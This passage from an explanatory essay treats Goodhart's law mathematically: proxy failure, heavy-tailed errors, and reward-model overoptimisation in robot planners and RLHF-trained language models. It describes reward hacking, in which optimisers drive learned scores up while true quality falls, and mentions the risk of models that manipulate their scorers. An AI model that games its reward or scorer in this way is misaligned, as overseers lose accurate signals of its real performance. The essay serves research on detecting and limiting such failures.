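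A 2023 article in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* by Yohan John, Leigh Caldwell, Dakota McCoy and Oliver Braganza extends the idea beyond economic policy, treating failures of proxies in brains, evolution and human institutions as instances of one pattern. In a University of Bonn interview, *What do peacock's feathers have to do with test scores in education?* (2023), Braganza says that a "fundamental information- or control-theoretical principle" is at work, in which using a proxy creates a pressure that pushes it away from the underlying goal.

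One of his examples is a campaign against rats in colonial Hanoi. The French administration paid a reward for each rat's tail, and soon people saw live rats without tails, presumably spared so that they could breed. Some residents set up rat farms. Another example is the peacock's tail. A large tail may once have been a useful sign of a male's fitness, but because peahens preferred larger tails, tails grew ever more extravagant. Both are cases of structural change, since the response to the proxy alters what the proxy indicates. The peacock example is more instructive because selection produces larger tails without any bird intending to cheat.

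Braganza allows that proxies can remain useful. The tail stops growing when its harm to survival outweighs the advantage in mating. Competition can limit the damage in a firm, since a company whose internal indicators have gone badly wrong will make poor products and lose customers. In control terms, the market acts as a second loop around the first, with profit as its measurement. Braganza accepts, though, that profit is itself only a proxy for welfare and misses ecological damage, for example.

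Adding more proxies can also help, especially when they measure different aspects of the goal. But a hospital or school then has to keep adding indicators as new distortions appear, which Braganza calls a "proxy treadmill". The indicators take staff time away from patients or pupils, and at some point it is better to measure less and rely more on people's own motivation.

The range of examples makes a good case that proxy failure needs neither money nor deliberate deception. The claim of a single control-theoretic principle is less secure. Braganza himself describes the unification of the mathematical models from different fields as the next step. An ordinary thermostat also lacks the pressure he describes. As with the heating element on the thermometer, the pressure depends on a shortcut and on something that favours taking it, which in his examples is a rat catcher's reward or natural selection.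 (The distinct ways in which hard selection on a proxy can go wrong need separate treatment.)

### Which breakdowns do harm?

Masking leaves the intended variable where it should be. The visitor's notes are misleading, but the house is at 20 degrees. Masking does harm only if somebody acts on the false conclusion, for example by switching off a boiler that seems to have no effect. A government could make the same mistake if it saw no connection in its records between its policy instrument and inflation, and abandoned the policy that was keeping inflation steady.

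Structural change does harm when a controller keeps steering by a relationship that the change has altered. Suppose a central bank wants spending to grow by 5% a year, and holds money growth at 5% because the two have always moved together. A banking reform then leads savers to switch into deposits, which adds 8 percentage points to money growth. To keep money growth at 5%, the bank must now make spending shrink by 3% a year, even though the money figures are exactly on target. If the bank only publishes the money figures and sets policy by something else, the same switch makes the figures less informative but doesn't affect spending.

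The correlation between the reading and the intended variable does not distinguish these cases, because a reading that a controller holds perfectly still has no correlation with anything, whether it comes from a good thermometer or from a money supply full of savings. Only a separate measurement of the intended variable reveals the difference. A second thermometer in the house reads 20, whereas the spending figures show a 3% fall instead of the 5% growth the central bank wanted.

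## When does maximising a proxy lower the quantity it stands for?

If a thermostat's thermometer has a constant error, the heated room will be off target by no more than that error. A maximiser, however, has no setpoint at which to stop. As it raises the proxy score, *M*, the intended value, *V*, may keep rising, level off, or rise and then fall.

### Four mechanisms

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways optimisation can break the link between a goal and its proxy.

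The simplest form of Goodhart's law is regressional. If the score is the goal plus random noise, anyone who picks the highest scores also picks favourable noise. The pupil with the best mark in a large year group is probably an able pupil who also had a good day, so her ability is a little lower than the mark suggests. Manheim and Garrabrant think no inexact measure can avoid this.

In the extremal case, a relationship that holds in ordinary conditions fails in extreme ones. For example, a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for, so damage at the top of its range is worse than the usual relationship between readings and damage predicts. A formula fitted to a narrow range of data can fail in the same way if it leaves out terms that are tiny within that range but large outside it.

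In the causal case, the optimiser's own action changes the link between the proxy and the quantity it stands for. Someone who chooses a windy area for windmills may build so many that they slow the wind. A teacher who alters pupils' grades changes only the measure, much as the heating element in the earlier example warmed only the thermometer.

Adversarial failure involves other people with their own aims. Manheim and Garrabrant cite the story of a British bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which supposedly led people to breed them, just as residents of Hanoi farmed rats.

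The four types often occur together, but they differ in how much harm they do. Regressional error makes *V* lower than *M* suggests, but the pupil with the top mark is still likely to be better than average. The other three can leave *V* lower than if nobody had optimised at all. Finding the point at which *V* starts to fall requires tracking *V* as the optimisation gets stronger.

### The turning point

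Suppose an optimiser multiplies the starting probability of each possible outcome by exp(*sM*), where *M* is the outcome's score and *s* is the optimisation strength, then rescales the results to add up to one. At *s* = 0 the probabilities don't change, and as *s* becomes very large, almost all the probability moves to the outcomes with the highest score. This reweighting gives the highest mean score of any distribution with the same Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting one. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio of new to old probabilities.

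Write E for an average under the starting probabilities and Eₛ for an average under the new ones. The mean of *V* is then

Eₛ[*V*] = E[*V* exp(*sM*)] / E[exp(*sM*)]

and differentiating with respect to *s* gives

dEₛ[*V*]/d*s* = Eₛ[*VM*] − Eₛ[*V*] · Eₛ[*M*]

The right side is the covariance of *V* and *M* under the current weights. It is positive when outcomes with above-average scores also tend to have above-average value. Mean *V* rises while this covariance is positive and falls while it is negative. Replacing *V* with *M* turns the right side into the variance of *M*, which is never negative, so the mean score never falls.

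*Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) calls this identity standard, and Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, prove it for robots that search for plans with a high learned score. In practice, it matters that the covariance is taken under the current weights. A designer usually checks a proxy on ordinary outcomes, which reveals the covariance at strength zero and therefore only the direction in which *V* first moves. Strong optimisation may put most of the weight on outcomes that were too rare to affect the check.

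### Three kinds of outcome

Suppose 90% of outcomes are ordinary, with a score and a value of 0. Another 9.9% are good, with a score and a value of 2. The remaining 0.1% are exploits, which score 6 because of a flaw in the proxy but have a value of −10.

| Strength *s* | Share of exploits | Mean *M* | Mean *V* | Covariance of *V* and *M* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 1.7% | 0.55 | 0.28 | −0.27 |
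| 1 | 19.8% | 1.91 | −1.26 | −8.05 |
| 2 | 96.3% | 5.84 | −9.56 | −1.78 |

Before optimisation the proxy looks good, because the score equals the value in 999 of 1,000 outcomes and their correlation is 0.70. Mean *V* peaks at 0.29 when the optimisation strength is about 0.42 and exploits are only 1.1% of outcomes. At a strength of 0.5 mean *V* is falling, but a comparison with its starting value would still show an improvement. Beyond about 0.64 it is lower than with no optimisation.

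Making exploits rarer postpones the fall but does not prevent it. If they start at one in a million, mean *V* rises to 1.48 at a strength of 1.83, then falls to about −10. A strength of *s* multiplies the ratio of exploits to good outcomes by exp(4*s*), so an extra strength of about 1.7 offsets a thousandfold reduction in the starting frequency of exploits.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a similar example with a much smaller gap between scores. Three outputs have starting probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2%, and true acceptabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. A proxy that partly rewards an irrelevant feature scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the rare and worst output gets the highest score. Under exponential reweighting, mean acceptability rises from 0.74 to about 0.86 and then falls towards 0.4. Because the worst output leads by only 0.02, it becomes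 as common as the best one only at a strength of about 160. Stopping well before then would have raised mean acceptability.

### Thin and heavy tails

These examples include exploits by design. Often there is no reason to expect any particular flaw, only some random error, *X*, in the score:

*M* = *V* + *X*

If *X* is independent of *V*, exponential reweighting keeps them independent, because exp(*sM*) is the product of a factor in *V* and a factor in *X*. The covariance of *V* and *M* then equals the variance of *V*, so mean *V* never falls as *s* increases. If both are Gaussian, that variance stays constant and mean *V* rises at a constant rate without limit. If both also have a mean of zero and a variance of one, the top 1% of outcomes by score have a mean score of 3.77 and a mean value of 1.88. For the top 0.01%, the means are 5.60 and 2.80. The mean score is twice the mean value in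 both groups, but harder selection still raises the mean value.

This argument requires E[exp(*sM*)] to be finite. The expectation is infinite if the error has a heavy upper tail, meaning that the probability of extreme errors falls more slowly than any exponential curve. In that case, theorists usually model the optimiser as accepting any outcome that scores above a threshold, where a higher threshold means stronger optimisation.

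To see how much the tail of the error distribution matters, suppose half of all outcomes have value 1 and half have value 0, and each score is the value plus an independent error. The table gives the average value of the accepted outcomes for three kinds of error: Gaussian with standard deviation 1, exponential with mean 1, and a power law in which an error exceeds *x* with probability *x*^(−2.5) for *x* of at least 1.

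| Threshold | Gaussian error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.51 |

To pass a threshold of 5, a worthless outcome needs an error of 5 and a good one needs an error of 4. With Gaussian errors, an error above 4 is about 110 times as likely as one above 5, so nearly everything that passes is good. With exponential errors, the good outcome is 2.7 times as likely to pass at every threshold, so raising the threshold does not improve selection. With the power law, an error above 99 is only about 2.5% more likely than one above 100, so passing a threshold of 100 depends almost entirely on the error.

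El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove results of this kind for a goal uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. They call Goodhart's law weak if the correlation between score and goal among accepted outcomes shrinks to zero, which makes further selection useless, and strong if the correlation becomes negative, which makes further selection harmful. When the error is exponentially distributed, the law is weak, and the correlation is exactly zero beyond a certain threshold.

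A power-law error produces the strong form because, when such an error exceeds a threshold, the average excess is proportional to the threshold. With the power law in the table and a threshold of 10, accepted outcomes with a value of 0 score 16.7 on average, while those with a value of 1 score 16. Within the accepted group, a higher score is therefore a sign of a lower value.

Gaussian errors also drive the correlation to zero, but extremely slowly. For a proxy with an overall correlation of 0.99 with the goal, El-Mhamdi and Hoang's approximation implies that problems begin when selecting about the top one in fifty billion. For heavier-tailed errors, they suggest that selecting even the top 14% could be too selective at the same correlation. The 14% figure is only a rough guide. In one of their cases, where the goal also followed a power law, the reversal came at about one in four million,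 while the same method of estimation would have put it at one in 256. If the goal has a heavier tail than the error, the correlation tends to one and the proxy improves as selection gets stricter.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) extends the threshold result to a broad class of heavy-tailed errors. If the error is independent of *V* and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average *V* of accepted outcomes returns to the average over all outcomes as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is thinner than every exponential and *V* has no upper limit, the average *V* of accepted outcomes grows without bound.

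They also cover a common method of training AI systems, which maximises the score minus a penalty for KL divergence from the system's starting behaviour, called the reference policy. When scores are heavy-tailed, the penalty may be ineffective. Suppose a policy behaves like the reference policy, except that it produces outcomes scoring above some high level *t* with probability *c*/*t*. This adds about *c* to the mean score, however large *t* is, while the KL divergence shrinks to zero as *t* grows. The mean score can therefore become arbitrarily large with a negligible penalty and no improvement in *V*. Kwa and colleagues don't claim that training would necessarily find such a policy. They think it more likely that score and divergence would both grow, in which case *V* could improve.

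How an optimiser searches also matters. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) analyses best-of-*n* selection, where a system generates *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest score. If the scores have sub-Weibull tails, a condition that allows some heavy tails, the selected score can rise no faster than a power of log *n*. This bound rules out the severe failure that Kwa and colleagues found for penalised training. It limits how far the proxy can outpace *V*, but does not guarantee that *V* increases.

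Kwa and colleagues call it catastrophic when the average *V* returns to its unselected level, but *V* is then no worse than it was without optimisation. If the errors are independent of *V* and outcomes are accepted when the proxy passes a threshold, the average *V* of the accepted outcomes can't fall below that level, because a higher *V* always makes it easier to pass. The online essay *Constructing Goodhart* also finds it surprisingly hard to build a model in which optimising a proxy does worse than not optimising, and concludes that unrelated noise is not enough. Optimising the proxy can lower the average *V* only if the error depends on *V*.

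### When the error depends on the value

Kwa and colleagues had evidence that error and value are dependent. They sampled scores from two publicly available reward models, the learned scorers that developers use to train chatbots, and found them mostly consistent with light tails. If the errors had also been independent of value, strong optimisation should have kept improving *V*, but earlier experiments on language models had shown true quality falling. They favour dependence as the explanation, though they allow that the earlier scorers may have had heavier tails.

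Even an error that averages zero at every level of *V* can limit how far *V* rises. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, *V* is Gaussian with a variance of 1. The error is Gaussian with a variance of 4 when *V* is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. At a high threshold, almost everything that passes is a mediocre outcome with a large error. Kwa and colleagues give the limit of mean *V* as 0, but it should be 1, since outcomes near the top of the noisy range need a smaller error to pass. The example still supports their point, because mean *V* would grow without bound if the error were independent of *V*.

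El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a much worse case. The error again has zero mean and the same variance at every level of *V*, but its tail is heavier at lower levels. The most extreme errors therefore come from outcomes with very low *V*, so selection favours those outcomes and mean *V* falls without limit.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommender system whose designers underestimate how far users' stated preferences drift towards what the system has already shown them. Among 100,000 candidate algorithms, the correlation between estimated and true satisfaction was 0.8. The candidate with the highest estimated satisfaction had a true score of 986, while the highest true score was 56,539. They do not consider such a simple model compelling evidence about real recommenders.

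Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption and redefine the categories by what happens to the goal itself. In the benign form, the correlation vanishes but the goal still reaches its maximum. In the weak form, the goal stays below its maximum, and in the strong form, it falls to its minimum. By these definitions, the independent power-law error that El-Mhamdi and Hoang called strong is weak. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), which applies the tail results to the training of general-purpose AI, keeps the older meaning of "strong".

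For a jointly Gaussian goal and error, Majka and El-Mhamdi find that the result is benign for any covariance between them if the goal has the larger variance. Without this condition, *V* can fall as *M* rises. For example, if *V* has a variance of 1, the error a variance of 4 and their covariance is −1.5, then *V* falls by a quarter of a point for every point of *M*. But *V* and *M* are then negatively correlated from the start, so an ordinary check would reject the proxy. Exponential reweighting leaves the covariances of Gaussian variables unchanged, so a Gaussian pair cannot produce the rise and fall of the three-outcome example.

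In their heavy-tailed case, the goal is exponentially distributed with a minimum of zero, and the error tends to be larger when the goal is lower. As the threshold rises, the average goal falls to zero. It falls faster if the error has a *lighter* tail, because any given extreme error is then a surer sign of a very low goal. How bad the outcome is therefore depends on how the error is related to the goal, as well as on the thickness of the error's tail.

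### The edge of the possible

A proxy's errors come to depend systematically on value when there is a trade-off between the proxy and something it omits. *Constructing Goodhart* uses the story of Soviet nail factories that had to maximise the number of nails and made huge numbers of tiny, useless nails. Adding machines raises the number of nails without affecting their size or strength, so the number is a good guide to how many machines to have. The shape of the mould affects both number and size. If the mould makes giant nails, a smaller mould improves both, but once no such improvements are left, changing the mould to make more nails makes the nails worse.

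Commenters on the essay reduced this to two variables. The true objective is *x* + *y*, the proxy is *x*, and feasible points satisfy *x*² + *y*² ≤ 2. Starting from *x* = 0.5 and *y* = 1, the optimiser can raise *x* without changing *y* until it reaches the edge of the feasible region at (1, 1), and the objective rises from 1.5 to 2. To raise *x* further, it has to move along the edge, which lowers *y*. It finishes at (1.41, 0), where the objective is 1.41, lower than at the start.

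Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, found the same geometry in Markov decision processes, a standard model of an agent that moves between states by taking actions and receives rewards. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. If there are finitely many states and actions, the possible lists of frequencies form a polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces. Expected reward is linear in these frequencies, so each reward function corresponds to a direction. If the angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's direction is less than 90 degrees, an optimiser that starts inside the polytope and heads in the proxy's direction also improves the true reward. When it reaches a face it has to turn, and after this or any later turn its new direction may lower the true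 reward.

Karwowski and colleagues tested many small simulated worlds, such as grids and branching trees, with randomly generated pairs of true and proxy rewards. In 19.3% of their experiments, the true reward fell from its peak as optimisation increased. This figure depends on how they generated the rewards and is not an estimate for real AI systems.

Their early-stopping rule requires a known upper bound, θ, on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. If the next step is at an angle φ to the proxy's direction, it could lower the true reward only if φ + θ is more than 90 degrees, which means cos φ is less than sin θ. The optimiser should therefore stop when the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times the length of the proxy's direction vector.

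In the two-variable example, θ is 45 degrees and the threshold is 0.71. Each unit of distance adds a full unit to *x* inside the disc but less than 0.71 on the edge beyond (1, 1), so the rule stops at (1, 1), the best point available. But if the true objective had been *x* − *y*, which is also 45 degrees from the proxy, continuing along the edge would have raised it from 0 to 1.41. Because the true objective is unknown during optimisation, the rule protects against the worst case.

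The stopping rule prevented every fall in the experiments, but it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the world. It also assumes that the proxy's gain per unit of distance shrinks as training continues. If that assumption fails, the rule may stop at a poor point but still avoids a fall. If the assumed θ is too small, the fall can be as bad as with no rule. To decide when to stop, the rule needs an estimate of how wrong the proxy might be. That estimate has to come from outside the optimisation, for instance from experts who judge a sample of behaviour.

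### Objectives that leave something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, ask how bad the result can be when an objective omits some of the attributes people care about. In their example, a recommender system has four such attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total utility is the sum of the four, and limited attention keeps the sum of their squares at or below 100. The designers reward only revenue and engagement quality, which are easier to measure than community well-being.

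Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16. As the optimiser shifts attention towards revenue and engagement, the two quantities it is rewarded for, the total rises to a maximum of 20, when all four are at 5. The optimiser then continues until revenue and engagement are at 7.07 each and the other two are at zero, which lowers the total to 14.1. The loss is modest because none of the four goes below zero.

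Their main theorem gives conditions under which maximising a proxy lowers utility without limit. More of any attribute must increase utility and use up more of what is feasible. For any level of utility, the feasible states that reach it must form a closed and bounded set, which roughly means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. At least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough, and the optimiser must pursue the proxy to its limit. Under these conditions, every fixed proxy that omits an attribute eventually brings utility below any given level. The converse also holds, so the guarantee fails without the closed and bounded sets.

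Suppose utility is the sum of two attributes, *a* and *b*, the feasible states satisfy exp(*a*) + exp(*b*) ≤ 2, and an optimiser maximises only *a*. Utility is highest at *a* = *b* = 0. Reducing *b* to −1 allows *a* to rise to 0.49. Reducing *b* from −1 to −10 adds only another 0.20 to *a*, and utility falls from −0.51 to −9.31. The optimiser makes this trade because its objective omits *b*, so it accepts any loss of *b* for any gain in *a*, however small.

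How far the theorem applies depends mainly on these conditions. The lowest possible value of an omitted attribute may not be disastrous, as in the recommender example, or the attribute may not compete with the rewarded ones. Real optimisers also stop at some point. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists this paper and the one by Karwowski and colleagues among works that consider limiting optimisation power to protect against misspecified objectives.

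Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine two other remedies. If the optimiser can keep every omitted attribute constant, any increase in a suitable proxy also increases utility, but this requires protecting a large and partly unknown set of attributes. People can instead replace the proxy regularly, each time rewarding the attributes that matter most at the margin. Utility then rises steadily if the optimiser moves slowly enough between updates and sacrifices omitted attributes only where that helps the rewarded ones. Combining both remedies leads to the best feasible state. At each update, however, people have to observe the omitted attributes, including those they left out because they were too hard to measure.

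## What happens when AI systems are optimised against learned or automatic scores?

Nobody can write a formula for a good summary or a deft movement of a robot arm, so developers often train a program to score them from examples. People compare pairs of examples, and the program, called a reward model, learns to give the preferred one a higher score. Developers then check how often its scores match people's preferences on comparisons that were not used in training. In a November 2026 study of robot planners, Bakshi and Bose found that in most of their tasks, a high match rate did not protect performance on the true objective when a planner searched hard for high scores.

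### A planner with a learned score

Their planner is a predictive controller, which simulates possible actions before choosing one. It starts from a cloned policy, a program trained to imitate recorded behaviour. At every step, the planner makes 256 noisy copies of the actions the cloned policy would choose over the next 20 steps. It simulates each copy and adds up the learned scores. Then it averages the copies, weighting each in proportion to exp(total score/λ), and carries out the first action of the averaged plan.

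This is the exponential reweighting described earlier, with an optimisation strength of 1/λ. Bakshi and Bose call the search gentle at λ = 3 and hard at λ = 0.01, where nearly all the weight goes to the top-scoring plan. The planner uses the true simulator, so its failures can't come from wrong predictions of how the robot will move.

HalfCheetah and Hopper are simulated walking robots. Crowd workers had compared 2,000 pairs of clips for each, and they agreed with the true ranking on 73% of pairs for HalfCheetah and 64% for Hopper. In two other tasks, where a robot arm opens a drawer or slides a plate, a simulated labeller with some random error agreed with the true ranking on 86–88% of pairs. Bakshi and Bose also compared clips themselves, without knowing the true ranking, and agreed with it on about 97% of the pairs they felt able to decide.

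The true return is the total reward the simulator gives for the task. A planner that uses a learned score never receives this reward. The table shows the average true return over 10 to 20 runs.

| Task and labels | Cloned policy alone | Learned score, gentle search | Learned score, hard search | Perfect score, hard search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, crowd | 412 | 480 | 262 | 980 |
| Hopper, crowd | 502 | 468 | 356 | 396 |
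| Drawer, 500 simulated labels | 898 | 707 | 504 | 1,090 |
| Drawer, 300 human labels | 898 | 851 | 216 | 1,090 |
| Plate, 500 simulated labels | 1,111 | 950 | 436 | 1,139 |

On HalfCheetah, harder search lowered the true return from 480 to 262 when it used a learned score, but raised it from 884 to 980 when it used a perfect one. The largest loss, 76% of the cloned policy's return, was on the drawer task with human labels. Hard search never opened the drawer in 20 runs, while the cloned policy opened it in all 10. On the tasks where search did harm, the scorers were 75% to 97% accurate on held-out comparisons.

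The Hopper result needs a different explanation, because harder search lowered the return even when the score was perfect, from 575 to 396. The planner looks only 20 steps ahead, and a plan can do well over those steps but leave the robot about to fall. At every search strength except the weakest, the robot fell before the end of most runs. The 20-step return is itself a proxy for the return over the whole run, and better labels would not make it a more accurate one.

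Hard search against a learned score helped on some tasks and did harm on others. When the arm had to open a window, hard search raised the true return from 295 to between 375 and 392, however many labels the scorer had. With 2,000 simulated labels instead of 500, hard search no longer did harm on the drawer task and raised the return from 899 to 948, but it still cut the return on the plate task from 977 to 319.

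### Why accurate labels were not enough

The scorer trained on human labels had the highest accuracy, 0.97, but the worst result on the drawer. Bakshi and Bose traced this to 55 of the 300 pairs, which the labeller had marked as too close to call. When they trained the scorer on all 300 pairs in their true order, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. It did equally well when they dropped 55 pairs at random. When they dropped the 55 close pairs and put the rest in their true order, it never opened the drawer.

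The planner chooses among 256 slight variations on one plan, so the scorer has to rank nearly identical options correctly. Testing the scorer on pairs that people found easy to decide gives little evidence of whether it can. In recorded runs, the arm guided by human labels pulled about 10 cm short of the handle. With simulated labels, it went to a corner of the workspace that the scorer rated highly but that was absent from the training data.

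The covariance condition implies that the initial effect of search depends on how well the score correlates with the true return among the planner's own proposals. For the drawer scorer with 500 labels, that correlation was only 0.07, although its accuracy on the held-out pairs was 0.88. The Hopper scorer's correlation with the true reward was 0.08 on the labelled data but 0.66 on the proposals. The correlation on the proposals predicted the initial effect of search to within 6% in eleven of thirteen settings.

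### The error spread times the distance moved

Bakshi and Bose also derived a limit on how far the scorer can mislead the planner in one choice. Let *w* be the factor by which the planner raises or lowers a plan's weight compared with giving all *N* plans equal weight. The distance moved is

*s* = √(average of (*w* − 1)²)

It is zero if the planner does not search. If the planner puts all its weight on the best of 256 plans, *s* is about 16. Let *e* be the scorer's error on a plan, its learned score minus its true return in the same units, and let σ be the standard deviation of *e* across the proposals. The learned gain is the rise in the average score that results from the reweighting, and the true gain is the rise in the average true return. Their difference is

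learned gain − true gain = average of (*w* − 1)(*e* − average of *e*)

An error common to all the plans therefore has no effect. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of the two root-mean-square sizes, so the learned and true gains differ by at most σ*s*. The difference equals σ*s* when the scorer overrates each plan in proportion to the extra weight that plan receives. So the largest true gain the planner can guarantee is the learned gain minus σ*s*.

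Suppose the 256 scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and σ is 0.5. If the planner splits its weight equally among the best few plans, the approximate gains are as follows.

| Plans kept | Distance *s* | Learned gain | Guaranteed true gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 256 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best 128 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Best 64 | 1.73 | 1.27 | 0.41 |
| Best 16 | 3.87 | 1.97 | 0.03 |
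| Best 1 | 15.97 | 2.8 | −5.2 |

The learned gain rises steadily down the table, but the guarantee peaks and then falls steeply. Past the peak, more computing power lowers the guarantee, because the distance grows with the square root of the number of plans while the top score grows much more slowly. With 1,024 plans, the guarantee for the top-scoring one is about −12.7. These guarantees describe the worst case. If the errors were independent Gaussian noise, choosing the best of 256 plans would still bring a true gain of about 2.1.

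A different weighting gives the best guarantee. Plans that score below a cutoff get no weight, and the others get weight proportional to their lead over the cutoff, divided by a temperature λ. Bakshi and Bose prove that the guarantee rises as the planner searches harder until λ*s* = σ, and then falls. Their rule is to stop at that point, which the planner can identify from its own weights. In the example, the planner again stops at a distance of 1.73, but the guaranteed gain is 0.53 instead of 0.41. If σ is as large as the spread of the scores, no positive gain can be guaranteed and the planner should not search at all.

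### The rule in practice

The planner needs an estimate of σ, but estimates taken from its scorers alone are unreliable. Bakshi and Bose trained five scorers on the same labels and found that disagreement among the scorers understated the true error by a factor of up to 2.8. They therefore took 100 pairs of the planner's own proposals and counted how often the score and the true return ranked a pair in the same order. If *c* is the share of pairs ranked the same way, the estimated correlation between score and true return is sin(π(*c* − ½)). For instance, a match on 75 of the 100 pairs gives a correlation of 0.71 and a σ of 0.71 times the spread of the scores.

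With this calibration, the robot completed the task in all 50 drawer runs and all 50 plate runs, and kept 94% and 86% of the cloned policy's return, respectively. Hard search on the same scorers had succeeded in 8 of 10 drawer runs and 6 of 10 plate runs. With the human-label scorer, every calibration switched the search off, and the planner opened the drawer by averaging its proposals equally.

These are good results for safety, but on HalfCheetah the designers would have done better to run the cloned policy without search, since it scored 412 and the rule scored 357. On Hopper the rule beat the cloned policy, 539 to 502. The rule is most useful to a designer who does not know in advance whether search will help. It required true rankings, which a real robot would not have, and a person who ranks the pairs instead may make the same mistakes as the scorer.

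Labelling clips of the planner's own behaviour helped more. Bakshi and Bose used half of their 500 labels this way and penalised plans on which the five scorers disagreed. Together, these changes raised the return on the drawer task under hard search to 975, above that of the cloned policy. The evidence comes from small networks in simulation, with two human labellers and mostly ten runs per result. The theorem also covers only the choice among plans at each step, not a whole run of many steps.

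### The overoptimisation curve

Before this problem appeared in robot planners, developers of language models had spent years training them against reward models, in a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and had often seen quality fall when they optimised too strongly for the reward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) was the first paper to measure this fall carefully.

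Gao and colleagues needed so many measurements that human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model, with 6 billion parameters, as the "gold" standard. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and used most of these to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against one of the smaller reward models while recording the gold model's score.

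They optimised in two ways, by best-of-*n* selection and by reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself. In both cases the small scorer's rating kept rising while the gold score rose and then fell. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these formulas fit the change in the gold score:

best-of-*n*: *R* = *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(α − β log *d*)

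The α term describes the early improvement and the β term describes the later damage. Under best-of-*n*, the gold score peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Under reinforcement learning, it peaks at *d* = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance.

Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data with *n* up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000. Bakshi and Bose found that a curve of the same shape fits their robot results, although performance fell from the start on the drawer and plate tasks and never fell on the window task.

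Larger reward models had a smaller β, and more training data also helped. Increasing the language model from 1.2 billion to 6 billion parameters did not make it overoptimise more, and the gold score peaked at almost the same distance. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to answers unlike those the reward model had trained on, since independent random error with thin tails would not cause a fall. For example, if longer answers are usually better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped improving the answers.

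They also estimated the benefit of retraining the scorer on fresh comparisons during the optimisation. If α and β stay the same, *k* equally spaced rounds add β*d* log *k* to the gold score, which makes the peak *k* times as far out and *k* times as high. This can't hold for arbitrarily large *k*, because the formula breaks down over very short distances, but the predicted benefit is consistent with the success of relabelling on the drawer.

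The gold model stood in for human labellers, so the experiment leaves out the gap between what labellers choose and what people want. Gao and colleagues also thought their language models were too weak to actively manipulate a scorer, and warned that the curves might not hold for systems that could.

### Why a reference policy is not a reference value

The usual protection in RLHF is to subtract a penalty from the average score, equal to λ times the trained policy's KL divergence from a reference policy. The reference policy is typically the language model after training on human demonstrations but before any training against the reward model (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

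The words suggest a setpoint, but the penalised problem has an exact solution that shows otherwise. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, give it as the starting point of their own method:

new probability ∝ reference probability × exp(*M*/λ)

This is the same exponential reweighting, with strength 1/λ. In principle, the penalty affects how far the system moves along the path but doesn't change the path. In the earlier example with three kinds of outcome, the best λ would be about 2.4. With a λ of 1, exploits would make up a fifth of all outcomes despite the penalty.

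Adding a constant to the measurement shows how a setpoint differs from a reference policy. If a thermometer reads 2 degrees higher than before, the thermostat lets the room cool by 2 degrees. If every answer's score rises by 2, the solution above does not change, because the constant cancels when the probabilities are scaled to add up to one. A system with a reference policy has no target score, so optimisation will raise the score whenever doing so requires little divergence from that policy.

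Unlike feedback, a reference policy also does not correct for disturbances. The penalty pulls the system towards a fixed pattern of behaviour, even if circumstances have changed and that pattern no longer works.

A learned score does not readily supply a setpoint. Liu and colleagues point out that comparisons between pairs of answers reveal only differences in reward. A reward model trained on them therefore has no meaningful zero, and answers to two different questions can both score 7 without being equally good.

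Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked like early stopping. It halted the language model at a shorter distance, but the gold score at any given distance was no better than without the penalty. They cautioned that this might depend on their training settings. Early stopping can still prevent much harm if the right stopping point is known. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino choose the strength by checking a small sample of answers against the true objective. Their method can give a reward model a negative weight if its higher scores go with worse answers.

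### Moving the reference and smoothing the path

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) compares the fixed penalty with two alternatives. The first, reference resets, periodically replaces the reference policy with the current one. In theory this only weakens the penalty. Each round multiplies the probabilities by exp(*M*/λ), so *i* rounds have the same effect as one round with λ divided by *i*.

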